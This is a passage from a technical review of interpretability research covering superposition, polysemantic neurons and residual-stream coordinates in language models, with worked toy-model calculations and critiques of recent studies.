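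There is evidence that some coordinates also meet the second condition. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) set one residual coordinate at a time to zero in every layer and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For each subject, they ranked the coordinates by how much removing each one lowered accuracy. The table shows average accuracy after removing the coordinate ranked first, tenth or hundredth for each subject.

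| Coordinate removed | Gemma-2-2b-it | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Most damaging | 42.0% | 22.0% |
| 10th most damaging | 52.4% | 69.0% |
| 100th most damaging | 54.3% | 72.0% |

The smaller drops may be noise. Each subject had only 50 test questions, so one question changes accuracy by two percentage points, and the researchers picked the worst cases from thousands of coordinates. A drop of 51 points is harder to explain as noise. If the axes were random, removing one coordinate would remove a tiny part of every feature, and accuracy should hardly change.

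Roh and colleagues found that the most damaging coordinates usually had large average values, and used this to pick out what they call domain-critical dimensions for each subject. Some of these dimensions had fairly narrow lists of top tokens. In Gemma, coordinate 2106 responded to "ATP", "NAD" and "phosphorylation" in a biology question, and coordinate 1046 responded to numbers, variables and operators in mathematics. The lists were less specific outside those subjects. In mathematics questions, for instance, most of the top tokens for coordinate 2106 were general words.

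Coordinate 334 ranked first in both biology and mathematics. Of its top 100 tokens in each subject, 84 were biology terms in the biology questions and 53 were mathematical terms in the mathematics questions. A reader with only the biology list would call it a biology dimension, much like the readers of a single dataset in the BERT study. Someone with both lists might call it polysemantic. Roh and colleagues think its one role is to mark words that identify the topic of the text. That is possible, but two school subjects are not enough to tell a general topic marker from a coordinate that happens to serve both. It would help to test whether the coordinate also picks out "plaintiff" in a legal question.

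It is also unclear why removing such a coordinate does so much harm. In the biology question that Roh and colleagues show in detail, coordinate 334 has a value of 147 on "biology" but 2,048 on the special token that begins the text. Setting the coordinate to zero removes both values. Park and colleagues describe evidence linking huge values on starting tokens to attention heads that concentrate on those tokens when the heads have little to add. If that applies here, the loss of accuracy may come largely from disrupted attention, and the link to biology may be incidental. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that the model's representations are polysemantic.

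### One category, hundreds of coordinates

Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims*, makes a much broader claim, that ordinary residual coordinates already carry meaning and that nobody needs to train an SAE to read it. The method uses only whether each coordinate is positive or negative:

1. Feed the model every token in its vocabulary separately and record the signs at a late layer.
2. Choose 50 example tokens for a category such as animals or professions.
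3. Find the coordinates whose sign best separates those examples from the rest of the vocabulary.
4. Score any token by the share of those coordinates on which it has the expected sign.

Nalagatla did this for 175 categories and measured the separation by AUC, the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random other token, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the best single coordinate for each category had an average AUC of 0.80, and the combined score reached 0.98. Three other language models gave similar results. Separation was clearly worse for random sets of 50 tokens and in models with untrained weights.

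An AUC of 0.80 sounds high, but it is a long way from a coordinate that stands for one category. For a single sign, the formula is

AUC = (1 + p₊ − p₋) / 2,

where p₊ is the share of category members with the expected sign and p₋ is the share of the vocabulary with it. An AUC of 0.80 therefore means a gap of 60 percentage points. If 80% of animals are positive on some coordinate, for example, so are 20% of all tokens. Qwen's vocabulary has about 248,000 tokens, which makes roughly 50,000 positive ones, nearly all of them not animals.

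The combined score does well because it counts many weak votes, and this would work on arbitrary axes too. On random axes, two vectors at an angle of θ radians are expected to have the same sign on a fraction 1 − θ/π of the coordinates. That is half of them at 90 degrees and two thirds at 60 degrees. With 2,560 coordinates, chance changes the fraction by only about one percentage point, so the signs alone are enough to tell which vectors are close together. The vectors for animals are similar, so they would have the same sign on many coordinates whichever way the axes pointed.

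Nalagatla also trained a conventional classifier on the full activations and found that its weights almost always had the same signs as the simple votes. He takes this as evidence that features line up with the axes. But a weighted sum of hundreds of coordinates is a direction like any other, and the agreement shows mainly that each coordinate contributes separately. One could test whether the model's own axes are better than others by rotating the activations at random and repeating the search.

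The figures in *Bag of Dims* make it hard to accept the paper's suggestion that polysemanticity may be confined to the MLP, with residual coordinates being more specific. Starting from 1,500 random tokens in Qwen 3.5-4B, Nalagatla searched for groups of tokens with a shared sign pattern and counted each pattern as a feature. An average feature used 897 of the 2,560 coordinates, so an average coordinate took part in about 525 of the 1,500 features. The role of a coordinate also changed from layer to layer, with no more overlap than chance would produce.

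The interventions support the same conclusion. Near the end of the model, Nalagatla flipped the signs of all the coordinates associated with a category while the model was generating text. The scores of that category's tokens fell by 5 to 24 points, depending on the model, while flipping the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect. Flipping a single coordinate from the category's set also did nothing. The effect appeared only once he flipped somewhere between 200 and 500 of them.

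## Superposition: how many features can share few dimensions

Superposition is a response to a shortage of dimensions, whereas rotated axes mix features whether or not there is a shortage. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, and according to the superposition hypothesis, language models represent many more features than that. The features' directions therefore overlap, which causes interference. When a token has one feature, its activation affects later layers as if several other features were also weakly present. This makes it unclear why training would produce overlapping directions. The standard explanation comes from a network small enough to work out much of its behaviour by hand.

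### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a long list of numbers into a short one and then rebuild the long list. The long list, x, contains n invented features. Each feature is zero most of the time. With probability p it is active, and it then takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

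- W is a matrix with n columns but only m rows, where m is smaller than n. Column i, written W_i, is the direction that feature i gets in the short list.
- h is the short list. It corresponds to the activations that a researcher can observe in a real model.
- Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying h by it measures how far h points along each feature's direction.
- WᵀW combines the two steps. Its entry for features i and j is W_i · W_j, which is the interference between them.
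- b is a learned offset for each feature. A negative offset removes small false readings.
- x′ is the rebuilt list, which should match x.

Training adjusts W and b to make the following error as small as possible:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)².

The importance I_i sets how much errors in feature i count, to reflect that some features help a language model's predictions more than others. No nonlinear function acts on h, so its axes are arbitrary, like those of the residual stream.

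Because the researchers invented the features, they could check which ones a network had kept. With five features and two dimensions, this depended on how rare the features were. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When each feature was active with probability 0.2, the network represented four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At probability 0.1, it represented all five in a pentagon. A version of the network without ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions.

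### Two features in one dimension

The simplest case shows why rarity matters. Suppose there are two equally important features, independent of each other, and only one dimension.

One option is to drop a feature. W = [1, 0] gives the whole dimension to feature 1, which the network rebuilds perfectly. The network always outputs zero for feature 2, which is wrong whenever feature 2 is active. The average square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the expected squared error is p/3.

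The other option is for the two features to share the dimension with opposite signs. With W = [1, −1], the single activation is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

| Active features | Probability | Outputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 1 | p(1 − p) | x₁ and 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 2 | p(1 − p) | 0 and x₂ | 0 |
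| Both | p² | The difference for the larger, 0 for the smaller | 2 × (smaller value)² |

The outputs are wrong only when both features are active. If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, for example, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, and both are off by 0.2. Each error equals the smaller of the two values, and its square averages 1/6 when both features are active, so the expected total squared error is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

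At p = 0.01, dropping a feature adds about 0.0033 to the loss, while letting it share a dimension adds about 0.000033, a hundredth as much. This is because the loss from dropping a feature is proportional to p and the loss from collisions is proportional to p².

This comparison slightly favors sharing, because a network that drops feature 2 could use its offset to output the feature's average value instead of zero. That lowers the loss from dropping to p/3 − p²/4, so sharing with zero offsets has a lower loss only when p is below 4/7. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version in which features are either on or off. In that version, the loss is p for dropping and 2p² for sharing, so sharing has a lower loss when p is below 1/2.

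Importance changes the threshold too. If errors in the two features have weights I₁ and I₂, and the offsets are again zero, sharing beats dropping feature 2 when

p < 2I₂ / (I₁ + I₂).

A feature with a tenth of the other's importance is therefore represented only if p is below about 0.18. Elhage and colleagues found similar behaviour when they varied rarity and importance in trained networks, with sharp transitions between ignoring a feature, representing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension.

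This scheme doesn't work without the ReLU. When only feature 2 is active, the raw reading for feature 1 is −x₂, which the ReLU changes to zero, the correct value. Shi and colleagues calculate that a purely linear readout could explain at most half of the variance of each on/off feature, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the readout can explain about 99% of the variance at p = 0.01.

Now suppose the two features are "is a country" and "is an occupation". Countries are at the top of the dimension's list and occupations are at the bottom, as on one of the turned axes earlier. A text that activates both features equally has a value of zero, the same as a text about neither, and here there is no second dimension to tell them apart.

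### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon adds features that share the same end of an axis. Place five directions of length 1 at equal angles, 72 degrees apart, and label them with the four groups from the invented list at the start plus animals. If countries lie exactly along the first axis, the loadings are:

| Feature | First dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 1.00 | 0.00 |
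| US states | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Occupations | 0.31 | −0.95 |
| First names | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Animals | −0.81 | −0.59 |

The features for countries, states and occupations all raise the first dimension, so a value of 0.31 there could come from a strong state feature, a strong occupation feature or a weak country feature. The second dimension distinguishes them because it is high for states, very negative for occupations and zero for countries.

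Suppose "Ohio" activates only the state feature, at strength 1. To recover that feature, the network measures h along the five directions, which gives 1 for states, 0.31 for the two neighbouring features (countries and first names), and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings but leaves the two false readings of 0.31. A negative offset can remove those, but it also lowers the correct reading, so the directions have to be longer to compensate. With a length of 1.20 and an offset of −0.45, the result is 1 for states and 0 for everything else.

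The correction is exact only for features at full strength. A state feature at strength 0.5 comes back as 0.28, and one below 0.31 comes back as 0. The pentagon therefore works better for features that are clearly on or off than for features that vary by degree.

The top-token list for the first dimension would probably not show the mixture. Any country with a strength above 0.31 outranks the strongest possible state or occupation. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 69% of countries exceed that threshold, more than enough to fill a list of twenty. States and occupations would appear only at lower activations.

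Turning the pentagon by 36 degrees changes the list. Countries and states now both load 0.81 on the first dimension, occupations and first names load −0.31, and animals load −1, so the top of the list is an even mixture of countries and states. The toy network works equally well in either position because WᵀW is the same. Superposition explains why five features share two dimensions, but the position of the axes determines which features appear together at the top of the list.

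In larger toy networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found similar shapes. The features separated into small groups that formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The groups used perpendicular parts of the space, so they didn't interfere with each other. The researchers said the pattern seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was at least partly peculiar to their toy model. Among the trained toy networks in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), narrow ones ignored some features even though all the features were alike, while wide ones represented every feature.

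### How far the packing can go

Two dimensions can hold far more than five features under favourable conditions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* includes a construction for features that are either on or off and never on together. It spaces n directions evenly around a circle, with length α and offset b given by

α² = 1 / (1 − cos(360°/n)) and b = −α² cos(360°/n).

Every feature is then recovered exactly for any n, but the weights must grow with n. Five features need the length of 1.20 and offset of −0.45 above, while a hundred need a length of 22.5 and an offset of about −506. Before the offset is added, the correct feature has a value of 507 and its neighbours have values of 506, so a little noise or a second active feature would ruin the result.

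Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Even among a million random directions, a given direction's largest overlap with any other is only about 0.08. Small overlaps can still add up when many features are active at once, so the number of active features matters as much as the total number.

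Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose a model stores m features as directions in d dimensions, at most k of them are active at once, and later layers must read each feature through a single weighted sum with a small error. They proved that a number of dimensions proportional to

k² log m

is enough, and that the required number can't be much smaller. The reason for the k² is fairly simple. If k features are active, each may contribute only about 1/k of the tolerated error to the reading of another feature. Typical overlaps shrink as 1/√d, so d has to grow as k². Doubling the number of active features therefore takes roughly four times as many dimensions, whereas going from a million possible features to a trillion only doubles the requirement.

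The theorem shows that very large-scale superposition is possible. It doesn't determine how many features a particular model stores, because it leaves out constants and nobody knows k for real text. It also covers only storage, whereas an MLP layer has to compute new features as well as store old ones. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit that computing features takes many more neurons than storing them. The proof applies to networks of fixed depth and numerical precision that must be able to compute any chosen set of simple combinations, such as "feature A and feature B are both present". The number of combinations can then grow almost as fast as the square of the number of neurons, but not exponentially. A network built for one particular set may need fewer neurons.

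### Which features should share

The calculation for two features also predicts which features will share a dimension. Let q be the probability that both are active, which is p² if they are independent. In general, the loss from sharing a dimension with opposite signs is q/3. This is zero for features that never occur together, but if they always occur together, q equals p and sharing is no better than dropping one of them.

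Trained toy networks mostly follow this rule. With four features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occurred together got opposite directions, while those that always occurred together got perpendicular ones. When there wasn't room for perpendicular directions, features that occurred together got neighboring directions, and with even less room they merged into a single direction. The theory therefore predicts that a dimension will combine rare features that seldom occur together.

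Some observations fit this prediction well. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which rarely occur together. The prediction also suggests that a feature should not share a neuron if it is often active alongside many others. For example, "this text is in French" is active on nearly every token of a French text, whatever the text is about, so it would interfere with many other features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports some neurons that seemed to be dedicated to a single feature of this kind, such as French text or code in the programming language Go, but cautions that other, rarer meanings are extremely hard to rule out.

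Mixed lists of places and people fit less well with the idea that sharing is a way to avoid collisions. In Udell's tables, one list contains "Indonesia", "Portuguese" and "Florida", and another contains "Canadians", "Americans", "Iceland" and "Europe". Countries and nationalities often appear together in text, and first names and occupations also appear in the same sentences. These lists come from SAE latents, so they test the language model only indirectly.

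Taking "together" to mean "on the same token" doesn't explain why places would share a dimension with nationalities rather than with, say, verbs. No token is both "Portugal" and "Portuguese", so the two features could share a dimension without colliding, but the same is true of almost any two categories of words. This reading also ignores context, since the residual stream at "Portuguese" may well contain information about Portugal.

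A better explanation is that interference between related features can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of toy network on real word statistics, using the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the" and "of". Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs, and the network had to compress and rebuild this record.

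In a network with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters, such as one for sports terms and another for proper names. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas" too, so when "December" makes the network read "Christmas" as present, that reading is often correct. The effect was strong for words about the Beatles. When the input contained only the word "Beatles", the network could hardly reconstruct it. In 81% of the real passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction.

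The clusters weakened in networks with more dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, which penalises large weights and is common in training language models. Keeping 10,000 words distinct and using ReLU to remove the interference requires squared weights that sum to about 10,000. In a network with 200 dimensions, a solution that relies on the correlations between words needs a sum of only about 200. Both mechanisms can operate in the same network. In one with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU.

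Language models may do something similar. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that related features point in similar directions instead of nearly perpendicular ones, although the evidence covers a fairly small set of features with human ratings. Features that overlap strongly can still be readable because, as Garg and colleagues point out, the direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction used to store it. Two stored directions can overlap heavily as long as the direction that reads each feature is nearly perpendicular to the direction that stores the other.

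This accounts for the lists of countries and nationalities, but it makes the theory harder to test. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls overlap between features that rarely occur together "incidental interference", and overlap that reflects a relationship between concepts "structural interference". If both are possible, almost any mixed list is compatible with superposition, because overlap between citations and Korean text would count as incidental and overlap between countries and nationalities as structural. A stricter test would measure how often pairs of features occur together and check whether that predicts the size and sign of their overlap.

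### "Social security" in three neurons

The dimensions discussed so far aren't individually passed through a nonlinear function, but MLP neurons are. A ReLU neuron's output can't be negative, so it can't represent one feature with positive values and another with negative values. The network has to use combinations of neurons instead.

To study how features share neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model. They used ten features and five neurons, trained a thousand networks for each level of rarity, and examined the best one. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature and the network ignored the rest. As features became rarer, some neurons came to represent several features while others still represented one. Once each feature was active less than about 4% of the time, the network represented all ten, each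 with a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so if every feature has its own pair, each neuron helps represent four features, and identifying a feature requires both of its neurons.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports a similar arrangement in real language models, the Pythia family. Many English phrases, such as "social security", mean something different from their parts. The model receives "social security" as two tokens and has to recognise the combination. There are far more such phrases than neurons in a layer, and at most one pair of words can end at a given token. According to the theory, word pairs should therefore be ideal candidates for sharing neurons.

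The researchers chose 21 such phrases. For each, they collected 2,000 short texts that ended in the phrase, 4,000 that ended in its first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 that ended in a different first word followed by its second word. They found many single neurons that distinguished the phrase from the alternatives almost perfectly.

On a wider range of text, the same neurons fire for many unrelated word pairs. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model fires for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The examples that activate it most strongly are also misleading. When the researchers searched 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples were the fragment "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

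The researchers found three neurons in the same layer that fire for "social security" but mostly not for "social" or "security" in other pairs. Each neuron also fires for many other things, sometimes more strongly, but these differ from neuron to neuron. When the researchers added the three activations together, "social security" scored higher than practically every other combination of tokens they observed, because hardly any other phrase activated all three neurons.

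These neurons are clearly polysemantic, and the phrase is easy to recover from their sum. Rotating the axes could alone produce the same pattern, so the researchers compared the neurons with random mixtures of neurons. The 50 best neurons for recognising each phrase did better than the 50 best dimensions after multiplying the activations by a random matrix. This suggests that the phrases are spread over particular small sets of neurons, as in the toy model, rather than lying in arbitrary directions.

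The weights provide a second piece of evidence. In the circle construction, packing more features into two dimensions requires longer directions and more negative offsets, so the researchers multiplied the length of each neuron's input weights by its input offset. In every Pythia model they studied, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the early layers had unusually large weights and strongly negative offsets. The researchers concluded that roughly the first quarter of MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

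The weight pattern is weaker evidence than the three neurons. The construction describes features stored in a space like the residual stream, and the researchers only expect the same logic to apply to neurons. They also acknowledge that the pattern could have another cause. For example, a neuron that detects a specific pair of words needs a high threshold so that it doesn't fire for either word alone, and a negative offset is the obvious way to create one, with or without superposition.

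Neither result directly shows that a layer has more features than neurons. The "social security" example comes from Pythia 1B, which has 8,192 neurons per layer, and the study tested 21 phrases. The researchers argue that a model must handle more phrases, facts and names than it has neurons. They estimate that GPT-3, which has 5 million neurons, probably stores information about more than 5 million people. This argument is plausible, but the researchers did not count the features in the model.

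SAEs have extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model with far fewer dimensions, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats this as direct evidence of superposition. But researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, and an SAE can split one feature of the model into several latents. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Finding many interpretable latents therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has many features. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), as of November 2026 superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

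### Superposition and polysemanticity are different things

Polysemanticity is a property of one dimension and superposition a property of a set of dimensions, though people often use the words interchangeably. A researcher can look for polysemanticity by studying one dimension alone, but establishing superposition requires knowing the features and their directions, or at least showing that there are more features than dimensions.

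Either can occur without the other. The table gives one small example of each combination.

| | Each dimension has one theme | Dimensions mix unrelated features |
|---|---|---|
| No more features than dimensions | Countries on one axis, occupations on the other | The same two features after a 45-degree turn |
| More features than dimensions | Twelve months on a circle in two dimensions | The pentagon |

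Turning the axes is enough to produce the top right case, and accidents of training can also produce polysemantic neurons in networks with more than enough dimensions for their features. Shi and colleagues, following Prieto and colleagues, therefore define superposition without mentioning neurons. Their definition requires that the features' directions overlap and that some readout can recover each feature accurately. Turning the axes affects neither condition.

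The bottom left case is less obvious. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, superposition necessarily produces polysemantic neurons, because a layer with more features than neurons must have neurons that respond to more than one feature. But a polysemantic neuron responds to *unrelated* features, and features that share a neuron can be related. On a circle of months, one axis might run from winter to summer and the other from spring to autumn. The circle construction can recover all twelve months from these two dimensions, yet most people would say that each dimension has a single theme. One could object that the months are really one two-dimensional feature, the time of year, in which case there is no superposition. Whether this example counts as superposition therefore depends on what counts as a feature.

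A layer in superposition can also contain neurons with a single meaning, as some of the toy networks with five neurons did. Finding a monosemantic neuron is therefore no evidence against superposition in the rest of the layer, and finding a polysemantic one doesn't establish superposition. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from a shortage of dimensions rather than other causes.

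## Shared words, shared categories and accidents of training

Some words belong to more than one of the groups in a mixed list. "Georgia", for example, is the name of a country and a US state, and is also a first name. If a dimension simply responds to the word "Georgia", a researcher who sorts its examples by meaning will find three groups, even if the layer has spare dimensions.

| Token | Possible readings |
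|---|---|
| Georgia | Country, US state, first name |
| Jordan | Country, first name, surname |
| Baker | Occupation, surname |
| Polish | Nationality, or an instruction to polish something |

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) names the splitting of words into pieces as one source of mixed activations. In a model that splits uncommon names, the token "Mont" might begin Montana, Montenegro or Montgomery. A model that reads from left to right hasn't processed the rest of the word at that point, so its activations can't depend on which of the three names it is unless the earlier text indicates which one is coming.

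### Separating a word from its meaning

Linguists call it polysemy when one word has several meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to measure how much apparent polysemanticity in neurons is really polysemy in the text. They chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different meanings from SemCor, a collection of text in which annotators have marked what each word means. They then recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the chosen word in pairs of sentences. The pairs came in four kinds, illustrated here with the word "plant":

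| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "plant" as a factory in both | "plant" as a factory, "plant" as a living thing |
| Different word | "plant" as a factory, "factory" | "plant", an unrelated word |

The researchers used cosine similarity to measure how alike the two sets of activations were. In all nine models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama-2 with 70 billion, pairs that shared only a word were more similar than pairs that shared only a meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared a word and 0.076 for pairs that shared a meaning. The order was the same when they compared which neurons were active instead of how strongly, and when they used sentences from Wikipedia, which they tested because SemCor's text dates from the 1960s.

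To compare the two effects, they defined a ratio:

R_lex = (S_word − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither),

where each S is the average similarity for one kind of pair. A positive value means that sharing a word matters more than sharing a meaning, and a value of 1 means that only the word matters. The ratio is easy to misread as a percentage. If sharing a word adds F to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds M, and the two effects simply add up, then

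R_lex = (F − M) / (F + M),

and the word's share of the total effect is (1 + R_lex)/2. In GPT-2, R_lex falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share falls from 87% to about 65%.

The early layers' behavior is unsurprising, since both occurrences of "plant" start from the same embedding. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the MLP amplifies this similarity, because R_lex is higher in the first layer than for the embeddings. But in GPT-2 it is only slightly higher, at 0.74 against 0.71, and it falls to 0.63 by the second layer. In BERT and a related model, it is below the embedding value from the first layer. The numbers fit a simpler account, in which information about the word enters with the embedding and becomes less dominant as the layers add context.

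The study also identified "form detectors" for each word, which are neurons that responded to that word consistently and more strongly than to other words. In GPT-2, 67% of these responded about equally to both of the word's meanings, and only 0.1% distinguished them strongly. Neurons that strongly distinguished two meanings made up less than 1% of every layer in the smaller models. Setting those neurons to their average values lowered GPT-2's accuracy at telling meanings apart by 8 percentage points, from 73%. Doing the same to an equal number of neurons that did not distinguish the meanings lowered it by less than one point.

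This distinction has some practical use, although the gains are small. A classifier identified a word's meaning correctly 89.8% of the time using only the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons, compared with 88.3% using all of them. ROME is a method for changing what a model predicts by editing its weights. Restricting the edit to selective neurons made its effect slightly more specific to the intended meaning, with a score of 0.540 instead of 0.519.

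### How much do shared words explain?

Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the SAE latents active on an ambiguous word responded about equally to both meanings. In GPT-2, an SAE with four times as many latents gave nearly the same result. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that these latents represent a word rather than a concept.

That doesn't follow, because a latent can respond equally to two meanings of a word without detecting the word itself. The researchers' main example is latent 5132 in an SAE for GPT-2, which fires on 47.5% of all inputs and responds about equally to both meanings of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "win". "Foot" and "church" don't share a word form, and a latent that detects something far more general, such as a part of speech, would behave in much the same way. The 18% to 36% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of latents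 that detect particular words.

For neurons, the researchers lowered each form detector's polysemanticity score by the amount that shared words should account for. This reclassified 6.5% of the neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic in layer 6 of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average across layers. They call these figures conservative lower bounds because they corrected only the 50 strongest form detectors for each word.

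They also report that about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated flagged neurons shared a word. This much larger figure counts pairs of inputs, not neurons, and the inputs come from a dataset built around ambiguous words. They acknowledge that it is not an estimate for ordinary text.

Another result is hard to interpret. The researchers report that removing 50 of the 3,072 directions in GPT-2's MLP activations eliminated the advantage of shared words over shared meanings. But in the same table, the removal raised the similarity of same-word pairs and lowered that of same-meaning pairs, which would increase the advantage. The figures are consistent only if the signs of both changes are reversed.

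Shared vocabulary can affect other measures too. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the most active neurons for positive and negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected for two random sets of that size. But both classes are film reviews, so neurons that respond to "actor" or "scene" would be active in both. The overlap could be high even if no neuron combined unrelated concepts.

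For a list of countries, states, occupations and first names, the shared-word explanation predicts that the groups appear together mainly because of ambiguous tokens. A neuron for the word "Georgia" wouldn't be expected to respond to "Ohio" or "Denise". To test the explanation, one can remove every token that belongs to two groups and check whether the groups remain. In the invented list at the start, "carpenter" might be removed because it is also a surname, but all four groups would remain, so shared words alone can't explain that list.

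Sometimes the shared word is in the output, and the inputs can look unrelated when listed together. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes "John" both in a text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

### A category the reader has missed

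Countries, US states, occupations and first names can all help to identify a person. News reports often put several of them side by side, as in "Ohio plumber Marcus Hill". A dimension that responds to identifying details would have one broad meaning. It should also respond to nationalities, ages, surnames and titles such as "Dr", but not to places that don't help identify a person, such as the Pacific Ocean.

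The groups could also share a grammatical slot. "Florida" and "Portuguese" fit in "a ___ man", but "Portugal" and "Denise" hardly do, so a dimension for that slot would respond to states and nationalities but not to countries or first names. Another possibility is that similar words follow the groups. An occupation can precede a first name, and a first name usually precedes a surname, so a dimension that helps predict names might respond to occupations and first names.

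*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata (October 2026), describes a language model neuron that responds to the Titanic and also seemed to have several unrelated functions. In many of the seemingly unrelated examples, the next word was "boat". The tool that labelled the examples missed this because it used only the text before each activation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the essay, therefore groups a neuron's activations mainly by the computation they take part in, and only secondarily by similarity of meaning. It still describes some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

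The best-known mixed neuron may also have a single meaning. Olah and colleagues had concluded from synthetic images that InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron does not detect a visual property that cats and cars share. Cammarata, who worked on that study, now thinks it does. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press report on his essay, the neuron responds to V shapes, including flames, the pointed faces of foxes, and the jets of water from fireboats. Round things such as balls and wheels push it in the negative direction.

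On this account, the old images were misleading because InceptionV1's training data contains a great many cats and dogs, so the optimisation could easily raise the activation by adding whiskers or fur. Cammarata's team adjusted the method to stay closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron. "V shapes" is also a better kind of label than "things people write on a form", because it predicts both how the neuron will respond to things that are neither cats nor cars and which things should have the opposite effect.

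Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) give more systematic evidence in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* that language models represent broad qualities that many words share. They studied 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. For each scale, they subtracted one embedding from the other in ten pairs of opposites and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then measured where 301 words lay along each direction in the embeddings of Gemma-3 models and compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

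The 28 scales were far from independent. Three directions captured 40% to 55% of the variation across all of them. These resembled the three factors that psychologists have long found in human ratings: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. When the researchers moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to associate winter with "kind". In general, the side effect on another scale was proportional to the cosine similarity between the two scales' directions.

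So overlapping directions can reflect real relationships between meanings. The study concerns qualities such as kindness, though, not occupations or countries. Moderate overlap between two groups also doesn't guarantee that they will appear on the same list. Suppose the directions for countries and occupations have a cosine similarity of 0.3. On a random axis of a 768-dimensional space where countries have a loading of 0.14, occupations have an expected loading of 0.3 × 0.14, or about 0.04, give or take 0.03. An unrelated group would often have a loading that large by chance. The shared category would explain the list only if the groups were much more similar than this, or if the model had a unit that responds specifically to what they have in common.

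SAEs can mix related groups for a different reason than the model does. In the toy model, features share a dimension most easily when they seldom occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) concludes roughly the opposite about latents, which it says mix features that often occur together, whether or not those features are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present in half of all inputs have zero correlation but occur together in 25% of inputs. Two features that always occur together, but only in one input per thousand, are perfectly correlated. The theory predicts more mixing for the first pair. A latent that combines first names with occupations might therefore only reflect how often both are present in the same activations.

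### Growth by association

A neuron might also start with one meaning and acquire others during training, each connected to one it already has. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. His example is a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy" as well, and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Without the middle step, the first and last meanings look unrelated. 高 describes a longer chain in a vision model. It starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends with broccoli.

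Ambiguous words could link countries, US states, first names and occupations in a single neuron. A neuron that first responds to countries might extend to US states through "Georgia" and to first names through "Jordan", then from names to occupations through "Baker". If this happened, the neuron should have started responding to the groups in an order consistent with these links during training, and the linking words should still activate it.

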